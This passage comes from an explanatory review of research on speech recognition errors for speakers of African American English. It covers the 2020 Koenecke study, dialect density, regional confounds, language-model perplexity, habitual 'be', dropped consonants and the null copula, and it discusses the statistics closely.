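Men had higher error rates than women in both groups, by 11 points among Black speakers and 4 among white speakers. Tatman had found the reverse with word lists on YouTube. Earlier work on conversation also found higher error rates for men, and attributed them to a more informal style, with shorter pronunciations and more stumbles. The matching had not made men and women comparable within each race, so Koenecke and colleagues also ran regressions that adjusted for age and clip length. The gender gap remained much larger among Black speakers.

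### Clips with more than half the words wrong

The same average word error rate of 0.35 can come from very different patterns of errors. If a system got about a third of the words wrong in every clip, a patient reader could probably follow most of what people said. But a system could also transcribe most clips well and the rest so badly that some speakers' whole answers were lost. The distribution of errors across clips is therefore a better guide to how useful the systems were than the average is.

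Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' error rates for each clip and assumed that a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 was unusable. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' clips (about 490) were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips (about 34). For a Black speaker whose job interview or court testimony goes through such a system, a nearly one-in-four chance that a passage is unusable is much more serious than a higher average error rate.

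The ratio between these two shares is about 14, compared with 1.8 for the averages. The larger ratio is not evidence of a second, worse disparity, because when one group's error rates are higher than another's, the ratio between their shares above a cutoff nearly always grows as the cutoff rises. If the clips in each group followed a bell curve, with the paper's averages and the spread implied by its standard errors, roughly a fifth of the Black speakers' clips and between 1% and 2% of the white speakers' would exceed 0.5. That is close to what the study found. The clips above 0.5 are the upper end of a general shift in error rates, so a handful of very bad recordings cannot have produced the gap.

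The cutoff is an assumption. A transcript with 45% of its words wrong is also hardly usable, and some errors are harmless. The 23% is based on averages across the systems, so it does not describe any one product. The share was presumably lower for Microsoft and higher for Apple.

### Error rates by place

The averages conceal large differences among the Black speakers. The paper gives the median error rate for each site, again averaged across the five systems, and the dialect density of a sample of clips from the three CORAAL sites:

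| Site | Speakers | Median error rate | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 0.18 | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 0.15 | not measured |

The systems did almost as well on Black speakers from Rochester as on white speakers from Sacramento. They did 18 points worse on Black speakers from Princeville than on those from Rochester, a larger difference than the average gap of 16 points between Black and white speakers. The size of the racial gap therefore depends heavily on which Black communities a test includes and how many clips come from each. The sites were not chosen to represent Black Americans as a whole, so the 16-point gap is not a national estimate.

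Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the Rochester speakers used fewer AAE features. To check, they had a linguist familiar with AAE measure dialect density in 150 randomly chosen clips, 50 from each CORAAL site. In the Princeville clip about "Carolina Enterprise", for example, the three pronunciation features were a missing final consonant in "at", a "d"-like sound at the start of "that" and a weakened "r" in "enterprise".

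That clip's density of 0.38 was high even for Princeville. Average density differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between each pair of the three towns, and towns with higher average density had higher error rates. Across the 150 clips, denser clips also tended to have higher error rates.

The density measure gives every feature equal weight, whether or not it would cause a recognition error, and it mostly reflects pronunciation. The average clip contained 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (Johnson, Everson and colleagues, 2022), which reused the annotations, reports the figures by site. In Princeville the density was 0.166 for pronunciation and 0.028 for grammar, and in Washington grammar contributed 0.004. A strong relation between density and errors would therefore mainly reflect pronunciation.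 The clips contained too little AAE grammar to rule out that grammar also causes errors.

The counts also depend on the annotator's judgment. Two other linguists each scored ten of the clips, and their scores correlated with the first annotator's at 0.92 and 0.74. The annotators therefore ranked the clips similarly, but one could still have heard many more features than another. Johnson and colleagues count 43 annotated speakers, of whom only 10 were from Princeville and 11 from Rochester, so Koenecke and colleagues decline to say whether the pattern reflects the towns or just the people in the sample.

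Johnson and colleagues added two more CORAAL sites, using their own annotators. The average density was 0.141 in Valdosta, Georgia, and 0.042 on New York's Lower East Side, which suggests that Rochester is not an outlier.

Dialect density might also explain why Black men had higher error rates than Black women. It averaged 0.13 in the men's clips and 0.096 in the women's. But the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The men may also have spoken faster or less distinctly in ways that the annotator did not count.

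### Black speakers from the East, white speakers from California

Every Black speaker in the study came from the eastern United States and every white speaker from California, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of race and region. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference in error rates could be regional, but they give two reasons for thinking that AAE is responsible. Error rates rose with dialect density, and the two Californian sites had similar error rates even though one is a state capital and the other a rural county.

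The relation with dialect density is the better argument, but a high count in Princeville could partly measure how Southern a speaker sounds, because White Southerners share some of the features that the annotator counted, such as the dropped "r". The paper fits a single line through the clips from all three towns, so differences between the towns, including regional ones, contribute to its slope. A similar slope among speakers from the same town would be stronger evidence.

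The similar results for Sacramento and Humboldt County are weaker evidence. They suggest that the systems handled some variety in Californian speech, but they don't show how well the systems would have transcribed a white farmer from eastern North Carolina.

Rochester's speakers were also Easterners, but their error rates were close to the Californians', so coming from the East was not enough to cause high rates. A specifically Southern effect is still possible, and it could matter a good deal in Princeville and perhaps somewhat in Washington.

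Other tests suggest how large such an effect might be. In 2018 The Washington Post and two research groups had more than 100 people from nearly 20 cities speak thousands of commands to smart speakers. People with Southern accents were 3% less likely than those with Western accents to get an accurate response from Google Home, according to NDTV's copy of the article. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's assistant tended to do better with Southern and Eastern accents. The differences were small, but short preset commands are much easier to recognize than conversation. On Tatman's word lists, which were much harder, YouTube's error rate was 10 percentage points higher for Georgians, some of whom may have been Black, than for Californians.

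Princeville's median error rate was 20 points higher than Sacramento's, and Washington's was 13 points higher. Region alone could explain both differences only if it had a larger effect than it did in any of these tests. It probably accounts for some of the errors in Princeville, and the true gap between Black and white speakers from the same place may well be smaller than 16 points. Koenecke and colleagues hoped that later work would compare speakers from the same region, and Scott and colleagues later did so in the Pacific Northwest.

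## Pronunciation or grammar in the 2020 study

Recognition errors on AAE could come from its sounds, grammar or vocabulary, and the remedies differ. A company could teach a language model AAE grammar from text alone, but it would need recordings of Black speakers to improve an acoustic model. Koenecke and colleagues did not have access to the internal workings of the five companies' systems, so they tested the possible causes indirectly. Black speakers' words were just as likely as white speakers' to be in the systems' vocabularies, and their word sequences were, on average, easier to predict. Yet when Black and white speakers said exactly the same words, the error rates still differed by a factor of about two. The researchers concluded that the gap arose mainly in the acoustic models.

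### Vocabulary

Speech recognizers typically have a fixed vocabulary, though it may be very large, and cannot correctly transcribe words outside it. They could therefore have made more errors for Black speakers if those speakers had used more such words. The researchers did not have the companies' word lists, so they reconstructed each system's list from every word it produced in any transcript, whatever the speaker's race. Google's reconstructed list had 8,852 words.

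The researchers then checked what share of the words spoken were on each system's list, counting every repetition. Google's list covered 103,142 of the 104,486 words from Black speakers (98.7%) and 97,260 of the 98,653 from white speakers (98.6%). Coverage for the other systems was also 98% to 99%. Even if every word missing from Google's list had caused two errors, that would have added about 2.6 points to the Black speakers' error rate and 2.8 to the white speakers', so missing words cannot explain the 16-point gap.

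This vocabulary check doesn't test whether a recognizer can handle AAE grammar, because that grammar mostly uses ordinary words. Any recognizer's vocabulary would include "be" and "done", even if the system couldn't handle "she be working".

### Perplexity

A language model can still make errors on an unfamiliar sequence of ordinary words. The companies' own language models were not available, so Koenecke and colleagues used three public ones: Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2. All three had lower average perplexity on the Black speakers' clips, meaning those clips were easier to predict. The averages were 115 for Black speakers and 153 for white speakers under Transformer-XL, 52 and 68 under GPT, and 45 and 55 under GPT-2.

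These averages seem to conflict with what the same models did on individual AAE phrases. The researchers chose five phrases in which a Black speaker had left out "is" or "are", and calculated GPT-2's perplexity with and without the verb:

| Phrase as spoken | Perplexity as spoken | Perplexity with the verb added |
|---|---|---|
| he a pastor | 305 | 67 |
| we going to the arc | 190 | 88 |
| we able to fight for the cause | 54 | 51 |
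| where they from | 570 | 20 |
| have you decided what you going to sing | 106 | 25 |

The researchers describe the AAE version's perplexity as considerably higher in all five cases, but in one the difference was only 54 to 51. In others it was much larger. Perplexity is an average per predicted word, so comparing it with the acoustic evidence requires converting it into a probability for the whole phrase. "Where they from" has a perplexity of 570 and two words to predict after "where", which gives a probability of about 1 in 325,000 (570²). "Where are they from" has a perplexity of 20 and three words to predict, which gives 1 in 8,000 (20³). GPT-2 therefore gave the mainstream version about 40 times the probability of the AAE one. A recognizer with a similar language model would write "where they from" only if the sounds favored it by more than 40 to 1.

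Black speakers' clips could still be easier to predict on average, partly because they contained fewer distinct words (5,651, compared with 6,280 for white speakers). Repetition makes the next word easier to guess. The researchers measured this effect with a simple model that ignores context and uses only each word's overall frequency. Its perplexity was 15% lower for Black speakers than for white speakers (386 compared with 452). GPT-2's perplexity was 18% lower for Black speakers, so repetition could account for most of that difference. The interviews covered different topics, so having fewer distinct words in the clips doesn't necessarily mean that the Black speakers had smaller vocabularies.

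The other reason is that AAE grammar was rare in these recordings. The annotated clips averaged 47 words, with about one grammatical feature for every two clips, or one every 94 words. If each feature made a phrase 40 times less probable, as in "where they from", average perplexity would rise by about 4%, say from 43 to 45. The greater variety of words in the white speakers' clips would easily outweigh that. Average perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether AAE grammar causes errors, though it is good evidence that the Black speakers' words were not harder to predict overall.

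GPT-2 is also an uncertain stand-in for the companies' language models. Koenecke and colleagues thought the commercial models probably had similar statistical properties, but they could not check. According to Mojarad and Tang, speech recognition systems with a separate language model typically use one that considers only a few words at a time. GPT-2 can use much more of the preceding text. A short-range model could have penalized AAE phrases more or less than GPT-2 did.

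The rarity of AAE grammar supports the researchers' conclusion better than the perplexities do. If every grammatical feature caused three wrong words, which is probably an overestimate, one feature per 94 words would add about 3 points to the Black speakers' error rate, far less than the 16-point gap. In Princeville, where there was about one feature per 36 words, grammar would add about 8 points. Grammar could therefore have contributed little to the average gap but still have been a serious problem for the people who used AAE most heavily.

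### The same words from Black and white speakers

To test the acoustic models more directly, Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, word for word. They found 206 matches of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a". All five systems made more errors when the speaker was Black:

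| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 16 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.0 |

The comparison of identical phrases is the study's strongest evidence that sound matters. A separate language model gives a phrase the same probability, P(W), whoever says it, at least when the phrase is considered on its own. The difference in errors must then start with the audio, although a language model can make it worse by turning an ambiguous sound into the wrong word.

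The paper's abstract describes the race gap as "equally large" on these phrases, which is true only of the ratio between Black and white speakers' error rates. That ratio averaged 2.0, compared with 1.8 in the full sample, but the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to about 10. Google's ratio was only about 1.5. Stanford News reported that error rates were nearly twice as high even for "the same words", but then gave the full-sample averages of 35% and 19% instead of the averages for the same words, which were about 19% and 10%.

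The study cannot show whether unfamiliar pronunciation adds a fixed number of errors per hundred words or multiplies the errors a system would make anyway. If it adds a fixed number, pronunciation caused 10 of the 16 points, and grammar and vocabulary caused the other 6. If it multiplies errors, pronunciation would cause a larger gap in the full sample than in the matched phrases, which were easier for everyone. Error rates on those phrases were a little over half those in the full sample for Black speakers and about half for white speakers. If pronunciation alone doubled the error rate, the white speakers' 0.19 in the full sample would imply 0.38 for Black speakers, slightly more than the actual 0.35, and grammar would not be needed to explain the gap.

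The choice of phrases also limits what the test can show about grammar, because a phrase qualified only if both a Black and a white speaker had said it. This rule excludes nearly all distinctive AAE grammar. "He a pastor" could not qualify unless a white Californian had also said it, and Rickford found that white speakers hardly ever drop "is". The phrase "and my mother was a" uses "was", which AAE speakers keep too. The test therefore shows that a large gap exists without AAE grammar, but it does not rule out further errors caused by that grammar.

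Some later accounts attribute the disparities to pronunciation more firmly than the study did. In *Uneven success*, a lecture on racial bias in speech recognition, Wassink (2021) describes the language model as "not prone to bias" and says the results "must be due" to phonetic factors. Koenecke and colleagues wrote only that the disparities arise "primarily" from the acoustic models. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) accepted that acoustic models were part of the problem but found that grammar mattered too, because there were more errors on habitual *be* and the words around it. Mojarad and Tang later found higher error rates in utterances with a null copula.

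Koenecke and colleagues attribute the result to pronunciation and prosody, which includes rhythm, pitch and vowel length. But matching the words did not match the speakers' regions or the recording equipment, so a difference in sound is not necessarily a difference in AAE pronunciation. The researchers also suggest that the companies had trained their acoustic models on too little speech from Black people. This is plausible, but none of the study's tests examined the training data.

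### A later test of predictability

Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to measure how much recognizers rely on predictable wording. They used five open systems and compared LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks, with CORAAL interviews from Rochester and Princeville. They sorted utterances by how predictable a language model found the text, added white noise at many levels, and fitted the equation

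e_predictable = e_unpredictable^k

where each e is an error rate. If k is 1, predictable wording does not help the system at all. At a noise level where a system gets half the words wrong in the least predictable utterances, a k of 1.4 means that it gets about 38% wrong in the most predictable ones.

Robertson and colleagues expected k to fall toward 1 on CORAAL if the systems' knowledge of word sequences fit AAE poorly. Instead, k rose from an average of 1.40 on the cleaner LibriSpeech recordings to 1.53 for Rochester and 1.67 for Princeville. They took this as support for the acoustic explanation, but acknowledged that the CORAAL values were probably too high because the equation fits less well when error rates are high. The safer conclusion is that predictable wording helped at least about as much in CORAAL as in the LibriSpeech audiobooks.

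Their error rates without added noise are easier to interpret. On the most predictable utterances, the most accurate system had an error rate of 14.6% for Rochester and 37.8% for Princeville. This group included 24% of Princeville's utterances and 18% of Rochester's, so less predictable wording cannot explain Princeville's higher error rates. Princeville's cassette recordings might explain some of the difference. Because these error rates are averages over many utterances, they could easily miss the effect of a rare grammatical feature, as the 2020 perplexities could.

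### End-to-end systems

The 2020 argument assumes that a recognizer has an acoustic model and a language model that can fail separately. End-to-end systems often don't separate the two. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a system directly estimates P(W | audio), the probability of the words given the audio. If a speaker says "he a pastor" and the system writes "he's a pastor", it may have misrecognized the sounds, or it may have learned from its training transcripts that "a" rarely follows "he".

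A system without a separate language model can still rely heavily on context. Robertson and colleagues found that the larger version of wav2vec 2.0, an end-to-end system, had a k of 1.57 on the cleaner audiobook recordings, compared with 1.31 to 1.42 for three older systems with separate language models. Wav2vec 2.0 as they ran it had no separate language model to replace or retrain, but what it had learned about word order could still cause errors.

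Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, added an external language model to wav2vec 2.0, an end-to-end system, to see how its errors changed on the 1968–1969 interviews from Washington, DC. They looked at words in which speakers might reduce a consonant cluster or say "-in" for "-ing". The language model cut the number of errors on those words from 12,734 to 8,283. Errors in which the system wrote a similar-sounding word fell proportionally more, from 1,006 to 277.

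But the language model did not remove the effect of pronunciation, even though the researchers had trained it on CORAAL's Washington transcripts, including those of the interviews they were testing. When speakers reduced a consonant cluster, the error rate for the utterance was 2.6 points higher without the language model and 3.1 points higher with it. Training on the test transcripts also probably made the overall improvement larger than a commercial system could expect.

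## Experiments on single dialect features

The matched phrases in the 2020 test contained almost no AAE grammar, so the test could not measure the effect of that grammar. Other researchers have used only recordings of Black speakers and compared speech that contains a particular AAE feature with speech that does not. Because all the speakers are Black, any difference in errors can't come from comparing Black speakers in the East with white speakers in California. But this design can't measure the gap between Black and white speakers, and a sentence with one AAE feature often has several others, which makes the effect of one feature hard to isolate.

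### Habitual be and other uses of "be"

Martin and Tang applied this approach to habitual "be" in 2020. The word suits such a test because AAE speakers also use "be" in the ways mainstream speakers do, as in "I will be going there tomorrow" or "be quiet". Since the word is the same in both cases, if a recognizer has trouble mainly with habitual "be", the grammar is a more likely cause than the sound.

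They found 3,635 instances of "be" in more than 105 hours of CORAAL interviews and labeled each one by hand. After excluding those from interviewers who were not Black, they had 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others. They tested Google Cloud Speech and DeepSpeech version 0.6. The systems' developers had reported overall error rates of 6.7% and 7.5%, respectively. Each system transcribed every "be" twice, once in a clip of the utterance (the stretch of speech between two pauses) and once in a clip of the speaker's whole turn, for more context.

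Martin and Tang counted a "be" as correct only if it appeared in the transcript and kept its grammatical role. Their example is "I be in my office by 7:30", which means the speaker is usually there by then. If a system wrote "I'll be in my office by 7:30", the usual scoring would count one error, "I'll" for "I", and treat "be" as correct. Martin and Tang would mark the "be" wrong, because the sentence now describes a prediction instead of a habit. They applied the same standard to other uses of "be".

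| | Google, utterance | Google, whole turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual be correct | 33% | 29% | 8% | 15% |
| Other "be" correct | 72% | 77% | 39% | 49% |
| WER before habitual be | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| WER before other "be" | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| WER after habitual be | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| WER after other "be" | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

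Google's system transcribed other uses of "be" correctly more than twice as often as habitual "be", and DeepSpeech did so three to five times as often. Giving Google's system the whole speaking turn raised its accuracy on other uses by 5 percentage points but lowered it on habitual "be" by 4. That drop is only about 16 instances and may be due to chance, but the extra context clearly didn't help with habitual "be". Google's language model may have learned from text in which "be" nearly always follows a word like "will", "to" or "might", which would explain this result. With more context, DeepSpeech's accuracy on habitual "be" rose, but only from 8% to 15%.

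Martin and Tang then used regressions to adjust for the number of words before and after "be", the error rates on those words, speaking speed, the estimated signal-to-noise ratio and differences between speakers. Habitual "be" was still harder for both systems to transcribe in both kinds of clip (p < 0.001 in every case). The coefficients ranged from −1.28 to −1.97 on a logarithmic scale. If each coefficient measures the full difference between the two kinds of "be", which fits the raw accuracies, the odds of a correct transcription were 3.6 to 7.2 times lower for habitual "be". The signal-to-noise ratio had no consistent effect.

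One alternative explanation is that people use habitual be mostly when they are relaxed, and also speak faster and drop more consonants then. Martin and Tang did not measure pronunciation, but they adjusted for speed and for errors on the surrounding words, which should capture much of the effect of a generally unclear passage. Grammar remains the best explanation for most of the difference.

### Errors on neighboring words

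Both systems also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". In Google's transcripts of single utterances, the error rate was 0.55 for words before habitual "be" and 0.37 for words before other uses of "be".

Martin and Tang suggest a "domino effect", in which one transcription error causes another. For example, if a system transcribes "melting" as "cooking" in the phrase "melting ice", its language model then gives "rice" a higher probability than "ice", so the system writes "cooking rice". Mojarad and Tang give an example from AAE, in which a system might turn "be comin'" into "became". That would be two errors in two words, a substitution and a deletion, and it would change something that happens regularly into a single past event. Mojarad and Tang credit the example to Martin and Tang, but it does not appear in the 2020 paper, and neither paper reports a system making this mistake.

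The evidence that errors spread from habitual be to neighboring words is weaker than the raw rates suggest. After adjustment, DeepSpeech had a higher error rate only on the words after habitual be, by about 7 points in single utterances and 13 in whole turns. In single utterances, Google's error rate was about 9 points higher on the words before habitual be and 4 points higher on the words after it, but the 4-point difference was not significant at the 5% level. In whole turns, habitual be had no clear effect on Google's error rate for neighboring words.

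However, these regressions also adjusted for whether the system had transcribed "be" correctly. If habitual be makes a system miss the word, and the miss then causes errors nearby, this adjustment removes part of habitual be's effect from the estimate. When either system missed a "be" of any kind, the error rate on the words beside it was roughly 24 to 37 percentage points higher. This is consistent with the missed "be" causing the nearby errors, but the same pattern would appear if errors on neighboring words caused the system to miss "be", or if unclear speech caused both.

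### How often habitual be occurs

Habitual be is rare even in CORAAL, where Martin and Tang's 376 instances amount to fewer than four per hour. The 1968–1969 Washington interviews contain nearly 10,000 words per hour, and at that rate habitual be would occur about once in 2,700 words. If each instance caused three extra errors, the feature would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall WER, so it explains very little of an average race gap. It matters more for people who use it often, and for anyone who relies on a transcript to find out whether something happens regularly.

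Habitual "be" is even rarer in the recordings that developers commonly use. In *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language*, Martin (2021) compared the transcripts of Switchboard, Fisher, TIMIT and LibriSpeech with those of CORAAL. Habitual "be" was far less frequent in the first four collections, appeared in far fewer transcripts and had a much narrower range of words around it. According to Mojarad and Tang, Martin later found that the AAE "done" and "ain't" were also infrequent in such collections.

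The rarity of habitual "be" in LibriSpeech and TIMIT is unsurprising. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks and TIMIT of people reading prepared sentences, so the feature could appear only if an author had written it. Switchboard and Fisher consist of telephone conversations, so its rarity there is stronger evidence about who took part.

DeepSpeech 0.6 was trained on three of the four collections (all but TIMIT), along with volunteers' recordings and public radio programs. The counts for those three therefore describe speech that DeepSpeech learned from, whereas Google did not disclose its training data. The counts make the scarcity of examples a plausible cause of the errors on habitual *be*, but only training a system with more examples could confirm it.

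AAE is also scarce in written training data. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 analysis by Deas and colleagues, which found that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models. Common quality filters removed AAE documents more often than documents in mainstream English.

### Detecting dropped consonants

Researchers can find habitual be by searching CORAAL's transcripts, but they can't find consonant cluster reduction that way, because the transcribers wrote "test" whether or not the speaker pronounced the final "t". In their 2025 study of the Washington interviews, Mojarad and Tang therefore used a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to the audio and marks where each word and sound begins and ends. They added shortened pronunciations to the program's dictionary, so that for every "test" in the transcript, it selected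 whichever of "test" or "tes" fit the audio better.

When the aligner detected "-in" for "-ing", wav2vec 2.0's error rate for the utterance was 4 points higher without an external language model and 3 points higher with one. Consonant cluster reduction had similarly small effects.

Mojarad and Tang thought that shortened words might be easier to confuse with others. "Tes", for example, differs by a single sound from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". But even without a language model, such similar-sounding words accounted for only 7.9% of the errors on the words they studied. The speaker's age mattered more than either pronunciation. The error rate was much higher for children and teenagers than for people in their twenties, and this difference was several times as large as the effect of a dropped consonant.

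### Dropped consonants and missing verbs together

Speakers often combine features of pronunciation and grammar in one sentence. If one recognition error leads to others, two features together could cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. Mojarad and Tang tested this in November 2026 on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers across all eight parts of CORAAL. They chose consonant cluster reduction and the null copula because both are common in AAE.

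CORAAL's transcripts leave out "is" and "are" where the speaker did, so the null copula was much easier to identify than a dropped consonant. The researchers coded some of the interviews by hand, used existing hand-coded data for others, and trained a text classifier to find further examples. The classifier was right in 299 of 300 test cases, and the researchers checked its selections manually.

They ran five open models without any further training:

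- Two Kaldi systems have separate acoustic and language models. Their developers trained the smaller on 250 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, and the larger on 2,500 hours.
- Two versions of wav2vec 2.0, with 95 million and 317 million parameters, had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks. They ran without a language model.
- Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English-only Whisper, has only 39 million parameters, but OpenAI trained it on far more speech than the others.

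Each system received at least 30 seconds of audio, with five or more of the speaker's utterances on either side of the one that counted. The researchers divided the utterances into three sets and ran four experiments:

1. In 4,891 utterances with a word that could lose its final consonant but no place for "is" or "are", they measured the effect of dropping the consonant.
2. In 2,706 utterances with a place for "is" or "are" but no such word, they measured the effect of leaving the verb out.
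3. In 2,439 utterances with both, they tested whether the two features together raised the utterance's WER by more than the sum of their effects.
4. In the same 2,439 utterances, they tested whether a missing verb made a dropped consonant more harmful to the word it belonged to.

The main results are below. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct transcription when the speaker pronounced the whole word with the odds when the speaker dropped the consonant, so 1 would mean no difference. The other effects are point increases in the utterance's WER.

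| System | Overall WER | Dropped consonant: odds ratio for the word | Dropped consonant: utterance WER | Null copula alone | Null copula, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 5.1 |
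| Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% | 1.23 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 9.0 |

Dropping a consonant made every system more likely to get that word wrong. If a system correctly transcribes 60% of fully pronounced words, an odds ratio of 2.16 means that it gets about 41% right when speakers drop the consonant. With Whisper's ratio of 1.23, accuracy would fall only slightly, for example from 80% to 76%.

The effect on the whole utterance's WER was much smaller because WER also counts the other words. If one word in ten becomes 19 percentage points more likely to be wrong, the utterance's WER rises by an average of 1.9 points. The largest increase in the table is 3.2 points, but it comes from an analysis that counts an utterance more than once if it has several such words. When Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance once, only the larger wav2vec 2.0 showed a significant effect, of 2.9 points.

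In every system, error rates were 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when the speech contained a null copula. For Whisper, which made the fewest errors overall, the increase was about 40% of its average error rate.

In experiment 3, no system showed the two features compounding each other's effects. Compounding would mean that if a dropped consonant adds 2 points to an utterance's WER and a null copula adds 5, an utterance with both has more than 7 extra points. But the estimates were imprecise, so the combined effect could be as much as 4 points larger than the sum of the separate effects, or 8 points smaller. A dropped consonant also had so little effect on WER that there was not much to compound.

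Experiment 4 was a better test, because dropped consonants clearly affected recognition of the word itself in four of the five systems. A null copula elsewhere in the utterance also lowered the odds of getting that word right, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. When both features occurred, their effects on the odds multiplied, as independent effects would. One subset of the data suggested compounding beyond this for the larger wav2vec 2.0, in sentences like "they walking". It was the only significant result in 30 tests, and one or two would be expected by chance.

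Larger models and more training data lowered overall error rates but did not make the systems noticeably better at handling either feature. The null copula's effect was somewhat larger in the bigger Kaldi and wav2vec 2.0 systems than in the smaller ones, though Mojarad and Tang did not test whether those differences were significant. They suggest that all the systems rely heavily on familiar word sequences, which a missing verb disrupts, and cite Magaro and colleagues (2026), who found that three recent recognizers did better than human listeners on coherent sentences but only about as well as the listeners when the surrounding words were scrambled.

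### When a system adds the missing verb

A system may fill in a null copula with the verb that a mainstream speaker would have used. One speaker in Washington in the late 1960s, explaining a children's game, said, "They almost alike, except you have to be in a line of some sort." If a system writes "They are almost alike", the meaning is the same, but "are" counts as an insertion in WER because it isn't in CORAAL's transcript.

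The penalty depends on the length of the utterance. The speaker paused after "alike", so "They almost alike" is a separate three-word utterance in CORAAL, and the added "are" gives a WER of 1/3, or 0.33. She then said another 25 words before pausing again. Without the first pause, the utterance would have had 28 words, and the same addition would have given a WER of 1/28, or 0.04.

A null copula also makes the reference transcript one word shorter, which can raise the WER slightly even if the number of errors stays the same. If a system writes "like" for "alike", the WER is 1/4 when the speaker said "They are almost alike" and 1/3 when she said "They almost alike".

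An increase of 9.7 to 13.6 points is about what one extra error would cause in an utterance of seven to ten words. CORAAL's utterances are mostly short, so much of the null copula's effect could come from systems inserting the verb. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was absent. The null copula probably also led to some errors on other words, because the systems did worse on those words in the same utterance, and inserting "are" does not in itself make "almost" wrong.

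CORAAL's transcripts keep a speaker's grammar but use standard spelling however a word is pronounced, so a system scored against them makes an error if it corrects the grammar or spells a word the way it sounded. From a first look at the system's output, Mojarad and Tang report that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" for "test" and "dat" for "that", though they did not count how often.

Whether an added "is" should count as an error depends on the transcript's purpose. A linguist or a court may need the speaker's exact words, while someone reading captions may not notice the change. A similar correction to habitual be can mislead any reader. Changing "Sue be singing" to "Sue is singing" loses the habitual meaning, yet it counts as one error, the same as adding a harmless "are".

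Systems could learn to make these corrections from the people who transcribe their training data. Heuser and colleagues compared CORAAL's transcripts with those from Rev, a transcription company that also trains its own recognizer on its transcribers' work. In its style guide, Rev tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who takes "English grammar" to mean mainstream grammar can't do both for "They almost alike". Heuser and colleagues suspect that both the transcribers and the recognizer tended to standardize AAE. They propose letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps a speaker's grammar, which would also clarify what a system should be scored against.

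### Uncertain labels and old recordings

The researchers could identify the null copula far more reliably than dropped consonants, so the comparison between the two features is uneven. Two people listened to 2,714 words and judged whether the speaker had dropped the final consonant. They agreed on 60.3% of the words, with a kappa of 0.18. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. The aligner agreed with one listener on 64.0% of the words (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 41.1% (kappa 0.06). Speakers often weaken a final consonant without dropping it completely, so many words may have no clear answer.

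Random labeling mistakes make the two groups of words more alike and the measured effect smaller. For example, if a quarter of the words in each group belonged in the other, the measured difference in accuracy would be half the true one. Consonant cluster reduction could therefore lower accuracy considerably more than the November 2026 results suggest. The 2025 study has the same weakness, because it used the same method and did not check the aligner against human judgments.

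The estimated effect of the null copula, by contrast, may be too large. In the utterances with both features, most of the examples in which speakers said "is" or "are" came from the 2015–2017 Washington interviews, while the examples without the verb came from across CORAAL, including tapes from the 1960s. Mojarad and Tang adjusted for differences between individual speakers, but not directly for the part of the corpus each recording came from. They acknowledge that part of the effect may be due to the recordings. Comparing sentences with and without the verb from the same interview would be a cleaner test.

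The study had no white comparison group, so it can't show how much of the race gap these effects explain. White speakers drop final consonants too, and the systems may not handle theirs any better. Mojarad and Tang also tested no commercial system, used only the smallest version of Whisper, and did not test newer recognizers that pass audio to a large language model.

A rough calculation suggests how much these features could contribute to the average gap. The annotated clips in the 2020 study had about 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar per 47 words. If each pronunciation feature causes 0.2 extra errors, as in the Kaldi example above, and each grammar feature causes one, they add 1.2 errors per clip, or about 2.6 points of WER. Doubling the effect of pronunciation, to allow for bad labels, gives about 4 points, compared with the study's gap of 16 points. These features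 may have caused more errors in the commercial systems of 2019, and other features, such as vowels, may cause more errors than dropped consonants do. But much of the gap could still come from causes that a count of dialect features would miss, including the quality of the recordings.

### Traces of the missing consonant inside the models

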